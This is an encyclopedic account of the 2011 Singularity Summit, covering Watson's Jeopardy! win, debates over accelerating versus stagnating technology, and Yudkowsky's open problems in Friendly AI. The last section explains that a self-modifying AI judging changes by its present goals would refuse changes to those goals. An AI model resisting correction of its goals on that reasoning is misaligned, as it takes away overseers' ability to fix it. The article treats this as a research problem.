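# The 2011 Singularity Summit in New York

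## The conference, its speakers and IBM's Watson

The 2011 Singularity Summit was a public conference on artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies, held on 15 and 16 October 2011 at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York. It was organised by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit founded in 2000 and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was the sixth Summit. The institute, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel had started the series at Stanford University in 2006, according to *Singularity Summit*, MIRI's index of the talks. The event stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008, then alternated between New York, which first hosted it in 2009, and the Bay Area.

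The organisers advertised a "TED-style" weekend, after the TED conferences, where speakers from unrelated fields give short talks to a general audience. That July, *Towards a mind-stretching weekend in New York* (Wood, 2011) reprinted their press release, which had Watson in its headline. Watson, an IBM question-answering computer, had beaten two human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February. The release billed one of them, Ken Jennings, as a keynote speaker alongside Kurzweil. Most of the programme had little to do with Watson and covered subjects such as regenerative medicine, swarms of robots and the history of Bayes' theorem.

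### Three meanings of "Singularity"

The Singularity, broadly, is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes hard to foresee. People at the Summit used the term in different ways. Four years earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute and one of the speakers, had distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

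The accelerating-change school, which Yudkowsky associated with Kurzweil, holds that technology helps produce more technology, so change comes faster now than it did 500 years ago. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. The event-horizon school goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who coined the term "Singularity". It holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from the past. In the strong version, nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because predicting what a smarter mind will do requires being at least as smart. The intelligence-explosion school, to which Yudkowsky belongs, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong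 version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process accelerates like a nuclear chain reaction until it reaches physical limits.

Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. A forecaster who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the other two schools. The event horizon school holds that no such forecast is possible, and the intelligence explosion school holds that the curve would bend upwards.

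The distinction was easy to lose. *The future cometh*, a two-part report on the Summit by the science news site PhysOrg, mixed two of the schools when it defined the Singularity as an event horizon that arrives when the accelerating rate of discovery approaches an asymptote. The distinction also matters for the arguments that speakers had that weekend. An economist who shows that growth has slowed since about 1970 has a serious objection to smooth exponential progress, but has said little about what would happen once machines could do research on machines.

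### Who spoke

Three lists of the 2011 talks survive: MIRI's index; *The Complete 2011 Singularity Summit Video Collection*, which the blogger and attendee Danaylov (2011) posted on 1 December; and a forum index, the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links*. The lists agree closely and together name 25 speakers.

| Speaker | Role in 2011 | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| Sonia Arrison | Writer on longevity | 100 Plus (on how longer lives will alter work, family and religion) |
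| Stephen Badylak | Regenerative-medicine researcher | Regenerative medicine: possibilities and potential |
| David Brin | Science-fiction author | So you want to make gods. Now why would that bother anybody? |
| Scott Brown and Dileep George | Co-founders of Vicarious Systems | From planes to brains: building AI the Wright way |
| Dan Cerutti | IBM manager for Watson's commercial use | Commercializing Watson |
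| Tyler Cowen | Economist, author of *The Great Stagnation* | The Great Stagnation; also a debate with Michael Vassar |
| Riley Crane | MIT Media Lab researcher | Rethinking communication |
| David Ferrucci | Leader of IBM's Watson project | Watson AI perceptions |
| Dmitry Itskov | Russian entrepreneur | Project "Immortality 2045": Russian experience |
| Ken Jennings | *Jeopardy!* champion | The human brain in Jeopardy: computers that "think" |
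| Christof Koch | Neuroscientist, Caltech and the Allen Institute for Brain Science | The neurobiology and mathematics of consciousness |
| Ray Kurzweil | Inventor and futurist | From Eliza to Watson to passing the Turing Test |
| John Mauldin | Financial writer | The endgame meets The millennium wave (on why the economic crisis will pass) |
| Sharon Bertsch McGrayne | Science writer | A history of Bayes' theorem |
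| James McLurkin | Robotics professor | The future of robotics is swarms |
| Michael Shermer | Author and editor of *Skeptic* magazine | Social Singularity: transitioning from civilization 1.0 to 2.0 |
| Jason Silva | Filmmaker and television personality | The "Undivided Mind": science and imagination |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype | Balancing the trichotomy: individual vs. society vs. universe |
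| Max Tegmark | Cosmologist, MIT | The future of life: a cosmic perspective |
| Peter Thiel | Co-founder of PayPal, investor | Back to the future |
| Michael Vassar | President of the Singularity Institute | Debate on the Great Stagnation, with Tyler Cowen |
| Alexander Wissner-Gross | Scientist, MIT | Planetary-scale intelligence |
| Stephen Wolfram | Creator of Mathematica and Wolfram Alpha | Computation and the future of mankind |
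| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Researcher, Singularity Institute | Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence |

Accounts that rely on the advance publicity also name the robotics professor Robin Murphy and the television personality Casey Pieretti as speakers. The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2011* (2011), an announcement from June, included both, and *Singularity Summit in NYC Next Week* (Arrison, 2011) still listed them. They almost certainly did not speak, because neither appears in any of the three lists of talks. Missing recordings would not explain their absence, since MIRI's index includes talks for which it has no audio, such as Jennings's. Ferrucci, by contrast, was not in the line-up a week before the event but became one of its main attractions.

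Three of the talks on AI and the brain are recorded in print mainly in PhysOrg's paraphrase. Wissner-Gross suggested that a global, human-level AI could emerge from quantitative finance and high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, and that it might already have done so. *The future cometh* gives no test for whether this had happened, which makes the suggestion hard to assess.

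George and Brown spoke for Vicarious, a start-up that was building vision software on principles taken from the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. They planned to start with software that understands images and videos as people do, then extend the same model to hearing, smell, taste and touch by capturing what those senses have in common with sight. The second part of *The future cometh* noted that they did not demonstrate a system.

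Koch argued that consciousness can be measured. He drew on the psychiatrist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which equates consciousness with a system's capacity to integrate information. On this view, consciousness depends on how a system's parts act on one another, whatever they are made of, so Koch saw the theory as a blueprint for building sentient machines.

### The match

IBM had wanted a new contest between people and machines since its chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Jeopardy!* was harder than chess in one respect, because its clues are in ordinary, often playful English and can be about anything. Contestants hear a clue, race to press a buzzer, and lose money if they answer wrongly.

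Watson's opponents were the best players the show had produced. PBS (2011) reported that Jennings had won 74 games in a row and Brad Rutter had won more than $3 million. IBM staged the match at its research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. Ferrucci (2013) recalled that the deciding round took place on 14 January 2011, a month before viewers saw it. The two games filled three broadcasts. Watson and Rutter were tied at $5,000 after the first broadcast, but by the end of the second Watson had $35,734 to Rutter's $10,400 and Jennings's $4,800. The final totals were $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

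Watson's most famous answer was its wrong response to the last clue of the first game, in the category US Cities. The clue described a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The correct answer was Chicago, but Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" The five question marks indicated very low confidence, according to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*. Watson would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue, but every contestant must respond in the final round.

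The score is weaker evidence of Watson's ability than the margin suggests. In *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), published before the match, IBM's researchers had warned that one or two games are too few to measure question-answering ability statistically, because large bets on a handful of clues can settle the result. IBM and the show's producers had also agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and clues that need spoken instructions from the host. *Building Watson* reports tests on more than 2,000 clues that the system had not seen before, which are better evidence.

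### From clue to buzzer

In those tests Watson's designers cared about the share of clues the system chooses to answer and its precision, the share of those answers that are right. The system answers whenever its estimated chance of being right exceeds a confidence threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer answers and, if the estimates are reasonably accurate, higher precision.

A small example from the paper shows how much depends on the estimates. Take 100 clues and a system that gets 40 of them right when it answers everything. With perfect confidence estimates, it could pick its best 50 and have all 40 correct answers among them, for a precision of 80 percent. With worthless estimates, any 50 clues would contain about 20 correct answers, and precision would stay at 40 percent. The two systems have exactly the same knowledge, and only the first could win at *Jeopardy!*

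After four weeks of adaptation, IBM's existing question-answering system got only 13 percent of a sample of 500 clues right. Even among the few clues it was most confident about, it got only 47 percent right. By 2010 Watson was answering 70 percent of clues with about 85 percent precision. Ferrucci and colleagues compared this with nearly 2,000 past games, in which winners typically answered 40 to 50 percent of the clues at 85 to 95 percent precision. During his long winning streak, Jennings answered 62 percent at 92 percent precision. The comparison somewhat favors Watson, which was tested without rivals, because the human players had to compete with two others for the buzzer.

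The paper illustrates the method behind these numbers with clues such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", to which the answer is Nixon.

Watson first analysed the clue. Programs parsed its grammar and looked for the focus, the part that the answer can replace to make a true statement. Here the focus is "He". They also looked for a word that gives the type of answer wanted, but "He" shows only that the answer is a male person. Many clues are more specific, but IBM could not simply build a database for each type, because a sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 types and looking answers up in existing databases worked for fewer than 2 percent of clues.

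Watson next generated candidate answers by running several kinds of search over encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. These were stored on its own machines because it had no internet connection during play. The searches produced several hundred candidates, in this case including both "Nixon" and "Ford". The searches were broad because later stages could not recover a correct answer missed at this one. The designers accepted having the correct answer among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues. A quick check then cut the list to roughly 100.

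Watson then searched for evidence for each remaining candidate, mainly by repeating the search with the candidate's name added. Adding "Nixon" turned up the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 programs scored how well such evidence supported each candidate. One counted the words that the clue and the sentence had in common, giving rare words more weight. Another measured the longest stretches of matching text, such as the date. Ford scored almost as well as Nixon on both, since the sentence contains both names. A third program separated them by comparing the logical structure of the two texts. The clue is about the person who received a pardon, and in the sentence that is Nixon.

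Other scorers caught other errors. For a clue about someone who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a question about which country shares Chile's longest land border, simple search favoured Bolivia, whose border dispute with Chile had been much in the news, while geographical evidence pointed correctly to Argentina. Ferrucci's slides, *Building Watson* (2010), include a subtler case, a clue whose answer is the "liquid" around a cell's nucleus. On type alone, plasma scored 0.7 and the right answer, cytoplasm, only 0.2. Watson's sources described cytoplasm as a fluid, and the system had to have learned from its texts that a fluid can count as a liquid.

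Finally, Watson merged candidates that were the same answer under different names, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe, and combined all the scores into one ranking. A learning program had set the weights for the scores. IBM ran the system on old clues with known answers, and the program calculated which scores were reliable for which kinds of question. Watson produced a best answer and a confidence in it, and pressed the buzzer if the confidence was high enough given the state of the game.

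This process originally took two hours per clue on one processor. Because the candidates and scorers can be handled independently, IBM could spread the work over thousands of processors and cut the time to a few seconds. Ferrucci and colleagues considered how the parts fitted together more important than any one algorithm. The pardon clue supports their view, since two of the three scorers described there barely distinguished the right president from the wrong one.

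### The three Watson talks

The Summit closed with Ferrucci, Cerutti and Jennings. MIRI's index lists a transcript of a joint session by Cerutti and Ferrucci on selling Watson and an audio recording of Ferrucci's own talk, but no transcript or audio recording of Jennings's.

Ferrucci talked about Watson's hardware, among other things. A reporter noted 2,880 processor cores, 15 terabytes of memory and a power draw of 80 kilowatts. IBM gives the same number of cores, spread over 90 servers. The public broadcaster KQED reports all three figures and adds 20 tons of cooling capacity, though some technical descriptions put the memory at 16 terabytes. A human brain uses about 20 watts, compared with Watson's 80 kilowatts.

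Ferrucci also talked about puns, which are an obstacle for a machine that works by matching text. *Jeopardy!* has categories like "tutu much", where every clue is about ballet, but the name is little help to a computer. In "Rhyme Time" the answer must rhyme, so the place where Pelé keeps his ball is a "soccer locker". Watson split such clues in two, found candidates for each half and combined them. Puzzles of all kinds make up only 2 or 3 percent of clues, but they tend to fill whole categories of five clues, and IBM's researchers thought that missing a whole category often meant losing the game.

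Cerutti spoke about what IBM would sell, with medicine and finance as the leading prospects. Eight months later eWeek's *IBM Exploring New Use Cases, Business Model for Watson Cloud Services* (2012) named the company's first targets as financial services, health care and government. The case for medicine was that diagnosis is rather like the pardon clue, with several candidate diseases to weigh using symptoms, test results and family history. Slides by Ferrucci mention an early trial in which IBM ran the unmodified quiz system on 188 diagnosis questions from a doctors' competition, but they include no score. Ferrucci also acknowledges in the slides that the main difficulty is that a patient's record, unlike a quiz clue, is long, has gaps and may fit more than one disease.

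Jennings spoke about losing and about people's growing dependence on machines. In *My puny human brain*, an essay from soon after the match, Jennings described arriving at IBM's laboratory expecting to be the hero and finding that the human was the villain, in "an away game for humanity". The press release for the Summit used a less comic passage, in which Jennings compared the two beaten champions to factory workers displaced by robots and predicted that machines would take other jobs too. In a later talk on the defeat, Jennings argued that people should keep carrying knowledge in their own heads.

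Watson did poorly in medicine. IBM worked with several leading cancer centres on a system to advise on treatment, and one of them, MD Anderson in Houston, shelved its project in 2016 after spending about $62 million. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to an investment firm. IBM's own account of Watson's work after *Jeopardy!* covers banks, weather forecasts and water use in California, but not medicine.

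## Whether technology was speeding up or stalling

In his opening address, Kurzweil treated Watson as a step towards a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a hidden partner and must decide whether it is a person or a computer. He expected a machine to pass by 2029. Later that day, Peter Thiel told the audience that society had turned against technology and that progress was too slow. On Sunday, Tyler Cowen showed a chart in which innovation's contribution to American growth had levelled off 30 or 40 years earlier.

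### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's argument starts from the price of computing. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown exponentially since the early 20th century, through several unrelated kinds of machinery. According to an attendee who wrote up the talk partly from memory, Kurzweil explained that whenever one technology nears its physical limits, another takes over. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and three-dimensional circuits were starting to replace flat ones. The write-up incorrectly gives 2029 as the date of the Singularity, which Kurzweil puts at 2045.

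Kurzweil argues that people underestimate such a curve because they expect change to continue at its recent pace. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his best-known corrective, that the 21st century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress". The number follows if the rate of progress doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final rate: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years at the pace of the year 2000. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 15,000. Both totals assume that progress as a whole has a rate that doubles, but medicine and transport have no unit of progress as convenient as computing's calculations per dollar.

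Cheap hardware is not enough without the software, so Kurzweil's argument also required the brain's design to be compact. He estimated it at about a million lines of code. A press report quoted in the online discussion *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010) gives the calculation. The genome has roughly three billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so it can be compressed to about 50 million bytes. Half of that describes the brain, and those 25 million bytes equal a million lines of code at 25 bytes per line.

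The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that a genome is not a design in this sense. It codes for proteins, and a brain results from billions of cells interacting as they grow. SkepticBlog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) pointed out that the two men agreed nobody could reverse-engineer a brain from its genome, but disagreed about whether the genome's size indicates how complicated the brain is. Kurzweil has a point, since whatever is innate in the brain has to come from somewhere, and the genome is small. But a short description can be very hard to find, and it can take a long process of development to turn it into something that works. The genome's size puts a rough limit on how much information evolution stored, but it can't be used to estimate how many years researchers would need to produce an equivalent.

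At the Summit, according to *The future cometh*, Kurzweil favoured machines that use principles taken from biology and thought it unnecessary to imitate the brain's physical form. At the press conference afterwards, a reporter asked what would become of our evolved drives once minds merge with machines. Kurzweil answered that people already sublimate those drives, largely into innovation.

### Allen's complexity brake

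Three days before the Summit opened, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware would keep improving but disputed that this would lead to the necessary software. As AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes the argument, human-level AI needs software that could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought each unlikely by 2045.

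They doubted the first because of what they called the complexity brake. Neuroscience advances irregularly, and each discovery tends to show that the next level down is more complicated than anyone had supposed. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their conclusion that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more". Duplication faces the same difficulty, because a scan shows how the parts connect but not how they behave. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reproduces their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate a bird flying. They also saw no sign that AI research was improving exponentially, and expected the brake to apply to building a mind from scratch too.

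Kurzweil (2011) replied to Allen in *Kurzweil responds* on 19 October, three days after the Summit closed. He complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book but engaged only with an essay from 2001. He argued that the brain's trillions of connections hold far more information than the genome, so the genome must specify repeated patterns rather than each connection, and a scientist who understands a pattern need not study every copy. He also pointed to Watson, which had acquired most of its knowledge by reading documents rather than from programmers entering it.

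Neither side offered a way to settle the matter. The complexity brake is a claim about the rate of progress in brain science, but Allen and Greaves supported it with examples rather than measurements. AI Impacts made the same criticism and added that even slow progress towards a distant goal does not show that a field will miss a particular date.

### Cowen's lost growth

Cowen's short book *The Great Stagnation* had come out that January. In it, he argues that the United States grew rich on "low-hanging fruit" (free land, major inventions still to exploit, and large numbers of clever children who had never been to school), and that most of it was gone by about 1973. The economist Arnold Kling noticed how alike Cowen and Thiel sounded, and Cowen mentioned in a comment under Kling's post that he had dedicated the book to Thiel (Kling, 2011).

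Cowen gave the most weight to income. Worth's *Tyler Cowen Doesn't Believe Tech Is Central Economic Driving Force* reports his debate that autumn with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, in which he said that median income had not risen since 1997 and was up only about 25 percent since 1973. That is roughly 0.6 percent a year, whereas the median family's income had about doubled in the quarter-century before 1973. Cowen added that the country had gained no net jobs in a decade and was generating new ideas at about a sixth of the rate of the 1920s and 1930s.

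Cowen argued in a comment on Econlib (2011) that the stagnation thesis compares two changes, so showing that life was better in 2011 than in 1973 does not test it. The right test is to compare the difference between the mail-order catalogues of 1917 and 1957 with the difference between those of 1957 and 1997. A shopper might prefer the 1997 catalogue to the 1957 one and still find that there was more change in the earlier forty years.

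Median income is a poor measure of innovation because it also depends on who gets the gains. A reader at Econlib noted after the Brynjolfsson debate that Cowen kept returning to flat wages without explaining why slow technological progress should hurt the relatively poor most. The Occupy Wall Street camp in lower Manhattan was four weeks old that weekend, and on the Summit's first day thousands of protesters filled Times Square. They blamed the richest one percent for much the same income figures.

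Total factor productivity, the subject of Cowen's chart, gets closer to innovation. It is the part of growth left over after economists subtract the contributions of additional labour and capital. In a standard version capital has a weight of one third and labour two thirds:

TFP growth = output growth − ⅓ × capital growth − ⅔ × labour growth

If output grows 3 percent, capital 3 percent and labour 1 percent, the unexplained remainder, or residual, is about 1.3 percent. Any mistake in measuring the other terms ends up in the residual. Kling, writing at Econlib, supposed that official statistics had missed improvements in the quality of equipment. If capital had really grown 4.5 percent, the residual would drop to about 0.8 percent. That would mean more technology in the workplace, as Brynjolfsson held, and less unexplained innovation, as Cowen held. Kling thought both might be right. But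 better measurement would also raise the output figure, so the residual might fall by less, or not at all.

Cowen spent much of his time at the Summit on the causes of stagnation. According to the attendee's notes, he said that science had become too specialised for ordinary people to follow, that it no longer told a compelling story about the future, and that financial incentives drew talented people into taking money from one another. He doubted that the country could build its existing energy system again under current regulations. He compared the oil shock of the 1970s to the quarrel that ends a romance, which brings out problems that were already there. Technoverse Blog's *What You Missed at Singularity Summit 2011* (2011) reports that he also blamed a society too "egalitarian" and soft, and recommended 19th-century Germany, but the summary is openly sarcastic and may well exaggerate.

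Cowen then debated Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute. It looked likely to be the weekend's most direct disagreement, since Cowen thought innovation was drying up and Vassar's organisation was preparing for machines that would innovate. Written accounts include very little of the debate. Cowen asked whether an AI might help people with dating. The attendee found Cowen's exchanges with the audience more useful than those with Vassar.

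### Thiel's two kinds of progress

Thiel's talk, "Back to the Future", depended on a distinction he later made famous in his book *Zero to One*. In *Peter Thiel's The Challenge of the Future*, Thiel (2014) describes building a hundred copies of a typewriter as horizontal progress, and going from a typewriter to a word processor as vertical progress. For whole economies, horizontal progress is globalisation and vertical progress is technology. China was progressing horizontally by copying the railways, air conditioning and cities of richer countries, sometimes skipping a step such as landline telephones.

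The Street's *Society Turned Against Tech, Thiel Says* (2011) gives the fullest press account of Thiel's argument at the Summit. He said that people talk about globalisation but have stopped talking about invention, and that even the phrase "the developed world" implies that rich countries have nothing left to do. He argued that globalisation is unsustainable without invention, because if billions of people adopt the American way of life with existing technology, they will compete for the same scarce resources. He expected conflict to follow.

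Someone in the audience asked about Apple, whose co-founder Steve Jobs had died ten days earlier. Thiel answered that the iPad's popularity supported his case, because Apple designs its products to hide the technology inside them. The Street quotes him as saying that the iPad suits "a society that is distrustful of technology", while Technoverse Blog has "a society which is actually not that technological". He made a similar point with *Star Trek*, in which Spock wanted to be less human and his successor Data wanted to be more so. These observations about taste do little to show that invention had slowed, because a product can be easy to use and still contain a great deal of new engineering.

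Thiel made more testable claims in his other writing and interviews from the period. In "The End of the Future", an essay in *National Review* that month, he wrote, "The speedup in information technology contrasts dramatically with the slowdown everywhere else." In August, McCullagh (2011), in *Peter Thiel thinks tech innovation has 'stalled'*, had quoted him as granting that there was "insane progress" in computers. The slowdown elsewhere was largely in energy and transport. *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?*, by Wang, lists the indicators. Real oil prices were above their peak of 1979–80. President Nixon had called in 1974 for full energy independence within six years, and President Obama was now asking for a third of that by 2020. Warren Buffett's biggest single investment was in railways, which mostly carry coal.

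Thiel admitted in the essay that progress is hard to compare across fields when each takes half a lifetime to master. He also blamed culture and government, but with weaker evidence. He wrote that a letter from Einstein would now get lost in the White House mail room, and that the Manhattan Project would never start. The government did not handle the real letter efficiently either. The banker Alexander Sachs had to read it to Roosevelt in person, and the committee Roosevelt then set up did very little until British physicists worked out that a bomb was practical.

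The link between slow technology and the financial crisis came from Thiel's talk at the 2009 Summit, which The New Atlantis covered live. He asked for a show of hands on several fears about the future. About 10 percent of the audience worried about robots killing people, and 30 percent worried, as Thiel did, that the Singularity would take too long. He argued that a loan is a claim on future income, so a society that borrows in the expectation of rapid growth will have a credit crisis if the growth fails to arrive. He dated the failure to 1973 and said that since then real wages had been flat and Americans had worked longer hours. A reader disputed both statements, pointing out that employers were paying far more in benefits and that average annual hours had fallen from 1,888 in 1973 to 1,792 in 2008. Thiel's credit argument could still hold if wages had risen, as long as they rose less than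 borrowers had expected.

Thiel saw entrepreneurs as the remedy. He told the Summit audience to start companies only to solve a hard problem, and to think about why the twentieth employee would join. The first few employees get credit as founders and the hundredth joins a working business, but the twentieth gets neither benefit and needs another reason to join. His example was SpaceX, which could recruit brilliant engineers because, he said, nobody else was trying to reach Mars. His fund looked for technology mature enough to work within a reasonable time and difficult enough to deter imitators.

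Two other speakers took a longer view of the slump. John Mauldin predicted that new technology would end the economic crisis, and Michael Shermer predicted that societies would keep becoming more cooperative, an idea the attendee traced to Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*. The surviving notes on both are too sparse to show how either speaker argued for his prediction.

### Whether both can be true

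Kurzweil measured how much computing a dollar buys, while Cowen and Thiel measured incomes, productivity and energy. These measures can diverge widely. Suppose computing makes up 5 percent of an economy and grows 20 percent a year, while everything else grows 1 percent. Total growth is the average of the two rates weighted by share, or 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.95 percent. Growth in later years depends on how computing's share changes.

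| Year | Computing's share if relative prices hold steady | Growth of the whole economy | Growth if computing's share stays at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.95% | 1.95% |
| 10 | 23% | 5.3% | 1.95% |
| 20 | 62% | 12.8% | 1.95% |

In the middle columns, computing's share of the economy grows and passes half after about 17 years. In the last column, the price of computing falls as fast as its output rises, so people spend the same fraction of their money on it each year. After two decades, computing output is 38 times larger but the economy has grown by only 47 percent, so Kurzweil's chart and Cowen's would both be accurate.

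Kurzweil's curve tracks falling prices, so it cannot by itself show that the economy will speed up. He also needed to claim that other industries will turn into information technology. The Kurzweil Library's *The Singularity Summit* (2011), which summarises two of his talks, probably from an earlier Summit, makes this claim explicitly, stating that exponential growth extends to biology and even energy, and that information and software will dominate the economy within a couple of decades. On this point he and Thiel really disagreed. Thiel thought that energy, transport and medicine were not making this shift, partly because of politics, and would not do so unless somebody intervened.

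### How the claims have fared

Kurzweil's predicted date for humanlike machine conversation looks good. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a Turing test in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human persona. They chose ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot in the title of Kurzweil's talk, 23 percent of the time. Five minutes is a lenient test, and Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029 calls for two-hour interviews. Results in mathematics are harder to dismiss as imitation. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems have since solved open research problems.

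Allen and Greaves may have been right about the brain, which neuroscientists are still far from understanding in detail. Their argument failed on building AI from scratch, the route they gave least attention. Language models learn from text, on hardware that became cheap enough roughly as Kurzweil had predicted. They also partly support his idea of a compact design, because the code that trains them is short. But what they learn takes up far more space. The 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, from 2020, occupy about 350 billion bytes, some 14,000 times his figure for the brain's design.

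Some of the energy trends Thiel cited have since reversed. Fracking made the United States a net exporter of petroleum in 2020, and the cost of solar power fell by more than 80 percent in the decade after 2010, much as Kurzweil's claim about energy would suggest. Productivity growth across the economy has changed less. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew about 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. Growth then recovered to around 2 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, still well below the post-war rate.

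Cowen changed his mind about the trend before chatbots took off. He sat on a 2021 panel whose general view, as Reason's *Is the Great Stagnation Over?* reported, was that the stagnation was ending. He has been more cautious about AI. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in January 2025, he guessed that it would add half a percentage point to annual growth, which would leave a country about 16 percent richer after 30 years than it would otherwise have been. He kept the figure low because human institutions adapt slowly and become the bottleneck. In June 2025, Thiel told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that AI was probably on the scale of the internet in the late 1990s, which had added perhaps a point a year to growth for 10 or 15 years. He was unsure that would be enough to end the stagnation. Both men expected something close to the last column of the table, in which a technology improves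 very quickly while most of the economy continues at its own pace.

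## The talks on risks from advanced AI

The Singularity Institute worried more about the goals of the first very capable machines than about how fast technology was improving. It used the term Friendly AI for a powerful AI whose goals are good for people and stay good as it changes itself. At the Summit, Yudkowsky listed problems that researchers would have to solve before anyone could build one. Jaan Tallinn argued that preventing human extinction was a neglected cause, and Max Tegmark asked what an apparently empty universe implies about humanity's chances of survival.

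### An AI that rewrites itself

MIRI lists a recording and a transcript of Yudkowsky's talk, "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence", and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the institute, later posted the slides. The press took little notice of the talk. *The future cometh* gave it one sentence and quoted Yudkowsky only on a different subject, whether copying a mind would mean capturing its quantum states ("It's all quarks"). Forum readers went through his list of problems item by item, and several doubted that the problems were real.

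*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky*, a short profile on Edge, identifies the central problem as how to describe agents that "retain stable preferences while rewriting their source code". Such an agent should readily want to keep its goals. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would foresee that taking it would lead to murders, which he now opposes. An AI that judges each change to itself by its present goals has the same reason to refuse a change that would corrupt them.

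Checking the change is harder. *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser's survey of the field from about the same time, reports Yudkowsky's argument that existing decision theories fail here because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same system of logic. The AI cannot foresee every action the successor will take, but it knows the successor will have a proof of safety for each one. To approve the successor, it must therefore infer "this action is safe" from "the system proves this action safe".

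Löb's theorem blocks that step. For any statement P, and any consistent system that includes basic arithmetic:

If the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then the system proves P.

An AI that could take the step for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the disastrous ones, so its proofs would be worthless. An AI could instead approve a successor that used a weaker system of logic, but then each generation would reason less powerfully than the last. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published a detailed account of this obstacle and some partial solutions. An AI that accepted strong evidence instead of requiring proof would avoid the obstacle, but it would run some risk of error each time it rewrote itself, which it might do many times.

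### Reasoning with too little time

An AI planning its next version also has to guess what a program will do before running it. This is a case of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. For example, standard probability theory requires the probability that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is 7 to be either 0 or 1, but someone without time to calculate the digit would sensibly say one in ten. Yudkowsky wanted a theory of such estimates for agents with limited time.

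A forum reader objected that this was only part of the general problem of maximising utility, a measure of how good an outcome is for the agent. That is true but doesn't help much, because an agent needs probabilities to work out which action has the highest expected utility.

Mathematicians have since made progress on this item. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) mentions that Paul Christiano was developing a "probabilistic metamathematics" that came out of a November 2012 workshop. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited loss. The method is far too slow to use, so the practical half of the problem remains unsolved.

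Another item concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning from observations. It assigns a starting weight to every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. The weight is 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so a program 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. Yudkowsky thought that even this ideal reasoner needed some further assumption to handle anthropic questions, in which the evidence includes the reasoner's own existence.

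Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or 99 identical people if it lands tails. Someone it created wakes up and wonders how the coin landed. *Anthropic decision theory*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, describes the two most popular rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from those who actually exist, so the probability of tails stays at 50 percent. Under the self-indication assumption, they give more weight to worlds with more people in their position, so the probability rises to 99 percent.

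Maximising utility does not automatically deal with anthropic questions, though the same forum reader thought it would. A ticket that pays $1 on tails is worth 50 cents under one rule and 99 cents under the other, and maximising utility doesn't tell the agent which rule to use. The Oxford report adds that neither rule alone settles a decision when identical copies all make the same choice. In a later forum debate, *Down with Solomonoff Induction, up with the Presumptuous Philosopher*, one participant wrote that there was still no great solution.

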